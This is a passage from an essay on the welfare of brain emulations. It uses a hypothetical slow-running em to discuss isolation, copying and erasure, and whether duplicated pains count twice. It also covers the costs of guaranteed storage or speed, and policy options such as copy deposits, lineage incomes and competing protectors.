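Joan can do better by saving up her running time. The computing that runs her at 1/1000 speed for a year could instead run her at full speed for 8.8 hours, so she could stay paused until Christmas and then spend the day with Ruth. They could talk, cook and argue at a normal pace. But Joan would experience one Christmas after another with nothing in between. In about 15 days of her own time, she would see Ruth go from 40 to 80, if Ruth aged as biological people do.

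### Being left out

Even trivial exclusion upsets people. In *Cyberostracism*, Williams, Cheung and Choi (2000) had 1,486 people from 62 countries play an online game in which they threw a virtual disc to two other players, both controlled by the computer. The less often participants received the disc, the worse they reported feeling and the less they felt that they belonged. A group of fast ems could exclude Joan in this way without meaning to, because they would finish a game before she could catch a ball.

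Isolation may be the closest thing to hunger that an em would face. Tomova, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, kept 40 adults alone for ten hours and without food for ten hours, on separate days. After isolation, participants felt lonely and wanted company, and pictures of people socialising produced more activity in a dopamine-rich part of the midbrain. After fasting, pictures of food had a similar effect in the same region. Brain scans can't show that the two cravings feel alike, and ten hours is a short time to be alone. But an emulation that included this part of the brain could probably crave company without a stomach or ghrelin.

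Company would cost a slow emulation much less than speed. Hanson expects most ems to run at about the same speed as the people they deal with, and a hundred retirees at 1/1000 speed could share a virtual village for little more than they would spend living alone. They could eat together, argue and reconcile, and nobody would have to wait for a reply. But Ruth could join Joan there only if she accepted that almost six months would pass outside for every four hours she stayed.

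## Copies, and what a guaranteed minimum would cost

Joan could also find company by having herself copied. The copy would start with her memories, laugh at the same jokes and run at the same speed. But if Joan can barely pay to run slowly herself, she can't pay to run a copy too. In Hanson's forecast, most other ems belong to large clans of copies, so she might feel that she lacks something everyone else has.

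### Whether an em is harmed by having no copies

If Joan wants a copy for safety, she only needs an archive. Suppose she has a 1 percent chance each year of losing the hardware she runs on, and an archive in another city has the same, independent chance of being lost. She would lose both in the same year only about once in 10,000 years. A war could destroy both at once, so the true risk is higher. Still, without an archive her life will probably be much shorter, which is a comparative harm.

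She might instead want a copy as a way of living more. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He couldn't be both of them, but each would be connected to him psychologically as he would normally be to himself the next day. Parfit concluded that this connection is what matters in survival, whether or not either person is him, and that dividing is about as good as ordinary survival.

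If so, an em that never divides isn't missing much. But Parfit also noticed that the two lives together would last twice as long as the rest of his own, and thought this might be a reason to prefer division. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) points out that Parfit never explains why the extra years count for so little. One possible reason is that nobody gets to live them all. If Joan has 50 years left and is copied, two women will each live 50 more years, and neither will remember the other's.

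Joan might have other reasons to want a copy. Parfit thought two duplicates could pursue ambitions that one person could not pursue together. For example, one Joan could take a job at a thousand times human speed while the other stayed close to Ruth. He also thought it could be unpleasant to live alongside your own duplicate, or to find that someone had duplicated your partner.

Some ems might want copies the way people want children. If Joan longs for a copy and can't afford one, she may be very unhappy, and her unhappiness would be felt deprivation. But only Joan would be deprived, since the copy she never makes doesn't exist.

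Person-affecting views build on this last point. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, nobody has a duty to create a happy copy. Shulman and Bostrom object that the strict version would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Less strict versions give extra weight to people who already exist, or hold that we should avoid creating miserable lives but need not create happy ones. Even someone who thinks two happy Joans are better than one can accept that a second Joan who was never created has no complaint.

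Ems may have more to fear from being copied than from having no copies. Hanson expects most of them to worry about mind theft, because a thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy, or get it to reveal secrets, and the original might never find out. A right to refuse copying would therefore protect Joan from the much greater harm.

An em with no clan of copies could still be relatively deprived. Hanson expects clans to share money and legal liability, and to negotiate with employers together. He also expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages and to discriminate against less common ones. An em with no copies would have nobody to pay her bills in a bad year. But insurance and fair hiring would help her more than having a copy would, because the copy would need money too.

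### Erasing one copy while another survives

Hanson's ems treat the end of a short-lived copy as forgetting, but Reason magazine's review of his book describes the copy as dying once its chore is done.

Suppose a firm copies Joan at 9 a.m. and erases the copy at 5 p.m. On Parfit's view, most of what mattered in the copy's survival is still there in the original Joan. The longer two copies have lived apart, the less of one survives in the other, so the loss grows gradually and doesn't become a death at any particular hour.

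If identity matters in itself, there have been two people since nine o'clock, and the firm has taken away one person's whole future. Parfit thought there was no further fact about identity beyond psychological continuity, but Kent warns that we might yet discover one. Before modern genetics, he suggests, people could reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA added a genetic fact, which many people now care about. A discovery about consciousness might similarly persuade us that each person can have only one successor.

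A careful employer could ask the copy again at five o'clock whether she minded being erased, and store her if she did. In *Superintelligence 18*, a commenter suggests merging her memories into another copy instead, but doesn't know whether this is possible. Either would be better for her than replacement by a newer mind that wasn't made from her, because that would preserve nothing of her.

One might also think that minds matter less if they can be copied. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) regards it as an open scientific question whether anyone could copy and predict a human brain, since quantum mechanics might prevent it. He is also inclined to think that free will requires a strong kind of unpredictability. An operator could predict Joan by first running a copy of her on the same inputs. Someone who bases moral status on autonomy might therefore conclude that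 hers is lower than a human's, but predicting her toothache would not make it hurt any less.

### Whether two identical pains are twice as bad

Aaronson asks whether trillions of identical copies would each have their own awareness or share a single one. The answer matters if an operator runs Joan's toothache on two computers with the same starting state and inputs, so that the runs match at every step.

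Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states of pain would produce two pains rather than one. If identical experiences counted as one, copying a brain in agony would do no harm, and torturing someone might add no pain to the world if an identical brain state already existed somewhere else. Your brain might also start producing experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it reached a state that had never occurred before, and stop two minutes later. Bostrom says an identical state probably does exist elsewhere, because the universe may well be infinite, and every possible human brain state would then occur somewhere. In that case, if identical experiences counted as one, nothing we did could ever cause or prevent any pain.

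Bostrom found only one philosopher, Zuboff, who had explicitly defended the opposite view. Zuboff imagines surgeons swapping two identical brains, piece by piece, between opposite ends of an operating table. If you are one of the brains, you don't seem to move at any single step, yet you finish at the other end. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours.

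Bostrom then considers how one pain might become two. He imagines dividing a computer lengthwise, so that every wire becomes two thinner wires. Drawing an imaginary line through the wires makes no difference. Inserting a sheet of insulation creates two computers, even if the same currents keep flowing, because each half can now respond separately if its input changes. Moving the halves apart doesn't change the number of computers. He argues that when the parts are unreliable or only partly separate, the number of identical experiences can be a fraction.

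This would matter for hardware that does everything twice to catch errors. Joan has one toothache if the hardware duplicates each tiny calculation and combines the results before the next one, because a single logic gate is far too simple to feel anything. She has two if it runs her whole brain twice and compares the results at the end of the day.

Kent has more sympathy for the view that repetition adds nothing. He imagines terminally ill 21-year-olds whose brains can be scanned before they die. We could run one of them, Alice, through the same life N times, or run N different people through one life each. The runs are isolated, so no Alice knows about the others. He calls the claim that repeating Alice's life adds no value "replication futility", and the weaker claim that it adds less than new lives would "replication inferiority".

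Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. If someone promised him an extra year as an emulation, he might be glad, but he would hardly be more grateful for identical repeats of that year. He also suggests that if consciousness depends only on how information is processed, it may not matter how many machines do the processing, since we could count any computer as several by imagining its wires divided. Bostrom's insulation test answers this last point only if what a machine would have done with different inputs can affect how many experiences it has.

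Kent sees no reason to prefer parallel runs to runs in series, if no disaster interrupts the series. So if identical experiences on two computers count only once, identical experiences that follow one another on one computer probably do too. When Joan's faulty machine restarted her ten times from the same archive, she had four minutes of toothache each time. If she was in a closed room and the runs were identical, replication futility implies that the last nine did no harm, and that nobody needed to hurry to repair the machine.

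Kent argues that a run in which Joan briefly saw a slightly different shade of red could hardly be worth much more than an exact repeat. A thousand Joans with almost the same toothache would then count for little more than one.

All of Kent's lives are good, and his view appeals partly because variety seems valuable. But a pain doesn't become less bad because someone else has already had it. One could therefore think that repeating a happy life adds little value, but that a repeated toothache is as bad as the first. In any case, Joan's operator should assume that Bostrom is right. If he is wrong, the operator has wasted some effort on a repair, but the opposite mistake could leave someone in pain.

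### One fast em or a thousand slow ones

With a yearly budget of B, someone could run a single em or divide the money among many. As storing an em costs M a year and running it at human speed costs P, n ems at speed s cost n(M + P·s). The time they live through in total, per outside year, is

n × s = B/P − n × M/P

When storage is very cheap, this is close to B/P regardless of how many ems share the budget. The table uses a budget of P. The middle columns use the highest storage cost implied by the TEPS estimates, 1/70,000 of P. The last column shows the result if computing were so cheap that storage cost 1/430 of P.

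| Number of ems | Lived by each in a year | Lived in total | Total if storage costs P/430 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 days | 365 days | 364 days |
| 100 | 3.6 days | 364 days | 280 days |
| 1,000 | 8.6 hours | 360 days | Not enough to store them |
| 10,000 | 45 minutes | 313 days | Not enough to store them |

One em at full speed and a thousand ems at about 1/1000 speed therefore experience almost the same total subjective time. If all that matters is the sum of pleasant hours, the two options are about equally good.

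One person with a year can do things that a thousand people with a day each can't, such as learn Portuguese or get over a divorce. A thousand slow ems would also suffer far more deaths per lived year. But if a thousand different people already exist, giving the whole budget to one of them leaves the other 999 with nothing.

It also matters whether the thousand ems exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom point out that running a mind faster benefits someone who already exists, so even people who see no value in creating new minds can approve of it. A charity with money to spare could speed up the slow Joan or make 999 more slow Joans. Both produce about the same number of lived hours, but only the first gives Joan more life. If the copies were identical and Kent's replication futility were true, making them would add nothing.

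Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of extra speed to rise steeply near the limits of the technology. At that point, dividing the same budget among several slightly slower ems would buy more lived time than running one at top speed.

### What a guarantee could cover

A society might guarantee every em's storage, so nobody is erased for lack of money. It might also guarantee a minimum speed, so every em experiences some time each year. Or it could pay each lineage a fixed sum, where a lineage is an original em and all the copies descended from it.

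Suppose there are a million ems in a thousand lineages, and storage costs P/70,000. We can measure the cost of each guarantee by how many full-speed ems we could run for the same money.

| Guarantee | Cost for a million ems | Cost for two million ems, same lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 14 full-speed ems | 29 |
| Storage and 1/1000 speed | 1,014 | 2,029 |
| Enough for one full-speed em per lineage | 1,000 | 1,000 |

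Storage is by far the cheapest option per em, but its total cost still grows with the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that claims to support would become "effectively insatiable" if digital minds could copy themselves freely. In their example, a government taxes the economy to pay everyone a basic income after AI has taken people's jobs. If each new digital mind has an equal right to that income, the payment must shrink as the population grows, until biological humans can't live on it.

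Paying according to benefit would be even worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life for the same energy, so the digital minds would get almost all the money.

Copies that find work also pay taxes, and if the economy doubled as fast as the population, a guarantee could keep up. The guarantee would fail if people made copies that could not support themselves. A storage guarantee removes the main cost of making such copies and leaving them paused. A payment larger than the cost of storage would be worse, because anyone who controlled a copy's money could profit by creating it. After 20 doublings, a million ems would become a trillion, and storing them would cost as much as running 15 million at full speed.

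A guaranteed minimum need not take much from humans or digital minds if something limits the number of claimants. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to digital minds, and giving humans 0.01 percent and digital minds the rest. They expect an economy with digital minds to be so rich that the third option could be at least 90 percent as good for humans as having everything.

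### How many minds might need support

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports forecasts that 67 experts made in early 2025 about digital minds, defined as any computer systems that can have subjective experiences. The median expert put the chance of one existing at 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. The experts thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be machine learning systems.

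If the first digital mind was such a system and arrived by 2040, respondents' median estimate was that digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Respondents disagreed about whether these minds' lives would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. They expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm, but limited support for giving them full civil rights. Caviola and Saad warn that the survey probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously.

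Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts systems that have enough of certain visible traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they are conscious. He estimates demand for various products and gets a median of about 5 million digital minds in 2030 and 250 million in 2035, though the upper end of his range for 2030 is more than 2 billion. A separate estimate, based on computing power, gives about 44 million in 2030 and 530 million in 2035 under moderate assumptions. He expects most of these minds to be companions, assistants and game characters.

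Neither forecast includes the number of emulations, but Shiller's work shows how much the cost of a guarantee might depend on how minds are counted. If one model on one set of chips talks to a hundred people as a hundred different friends, he counts a hundred minds. He assumes that each friend is active for about six hours a week, so 28 of them together run for as long as one mind that never stops. A guarantee per mind would therefore pay these friends 28 times as much as a guarantee per hour of activity.

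He leaves out minds that people create but hardly use. For example, someone might try ten virtual therapists before choosing one. If the therapists were emulations, a storage guarantee would have to cover the nine rejected ones too, perhaps for centuries.

Shiller expects demand, more than computing power, to limit the number of digital minds, since companies will build them only as long as people want them. This gives some reason to hope that claims for support would not grow without end. But Shiller's reasoning depends on digital minds existing to serve human needs, and an em that could copy itself might do so for its own reasons.

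### Limiting copies and charging the copier

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans in the same position. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit how many they made. Governments could issue a fixed number of permits, or require parents to deposit enough money for the child's needs. If such rules would be fair for those humans, they could be fair for ems too.

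Limits on copying restrict reproductive freedom, but most ems could lead good lives without copies, and those who wanted safety could still have archives. Enforcement would be a bigger problem. Hanson thinks limiting copying would take strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Someone would have to check what was running on every large computer, and a country that refused could attract all the business.

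A deposit might be easier to collect, since hardware owners could ask for proof of it before running a new em. If savings earn 5 percent a year after inflation, permanent storage requires a deposit of 20 × M. With storage at P/70,000, that equals the price of about two and a half hours at full speed. A deposit that also covered running at 1/1000 speed would equal the price of more than seven days at full speed.

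Short-lived copies do most of the work in Hanson's forecast. The storage deposit would make an eight-hour copy about a third more expensive, while the larger deposit would multiply its cost by 23. Hanson estimates that such copies cut employers' costs by a factor of two or three. Eight-hour copies would therefore remain profitable with a storage deposit, but one-hour copies would not, because they would cost three and a half times as much as before. At the lowest TEPS ratio, however, the storage deposit would cost as much as 32 seconds at full speed, and employers would barely notice it.

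Letting people who make copies pay later, without a deposit, would protect the copies less well. If Joan borrows money to make a copy and then goes bankrupt, the copy has no one to collect the money from.

### One income per lineage

A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* proposes giving each lineage one basic income and one set of votes, whether it has one member or a billion. An em could copy itself freely, but the copies would have to share the income and votes. This would cap the cost of the guarantee, and nobody would need to count copies.

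A guaranteed minimum paid to each lineage would not protect an individual em from her relatives. If a lineage receives P a year and has 30,000 members, each can run at about 1/52,500 of human speed, or ten minutes of life a year. With 70,000 members, the money would cover only storage. Another commenter suggests that even a dictatorship within a lineage might be fair, because every member shares the character of whoever set it up and made the same choices before they split. This argument is poor once copies have lived apart for decades. Even at the start, someone who agreed to a plan may not have known that she would wake up as the copy who lost out.

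A lineage must also let members leave at some point, or an em could be stuck forever with copies who want to erase her. One objector asks when a copy becomes different enough to count as a child with rights of its own. The proposal's author suggests a yearly quota for new lineages, linked to economic growth. Those who don't get a place would run extremely slowly or pause until one becomes free.

Waiting at 1/1000 speed would be cheap and need not be unpleasant. But if 2,000 ems apply each year for 1,000 places, the queue will hold 10,000 after ten years, and a newcomer will have to wait another ten. She would experience less than four days of that wait, but with a 1 percent yearly risk of a fatal disaster, she would have about a 10 percent chance of dying before it ended. The queue would keep growing unless the number of places caught up with the number of applicants.

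Voting rules matter too, because voters could cut the guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly, but that weighting votes by speed might be feasible. An em running at 1/1000 speed would then have a thousandth of a vote, so the ems who most needed the guarantee would have the least say in whether to keep it.

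### Competing protectors

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) doubts that any single authority would reliably look after emulations. Officials can be selfish or ignorant, and interest groups might take over a system for licensing people who create emulations. He also finds little solid evidence that review boards do much to protect research subjects.

He thinks emulations would be safer if they could choose among several independent providers. They could pay competing companies to protect them, or choose which country to be citizens of and pay taxes to. A company that treated its customers badly would lose them to its rivals. This might work well for an emulation with a good income, as long as she could move her data without the old company's permission.

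Chomanski assumes that emulations can earn money, but those who most need a guaranteed minimum can't, so no company would compete for them as customers. A public payment for storage, which each emulation could take to any provider, would give even the poorest some choice.

But a paused em can't compare providers or complain. Chomanski addresses a similar problem with emulated animals, which could not sign contracts, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could protect paused ems, though it would also give those people a financial interest in finding abuse, or even in letting it happen.

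People could also arrange protection before they are scanned, while they still have money and can refuse the scan. Chomanski suggests this for emulations that would be the same person as the original. A contract could include a deposit for storage and name someone with the power to move the data. It would need to cover later copies, or a firm could keep its promise to the first Joan and erase the others.
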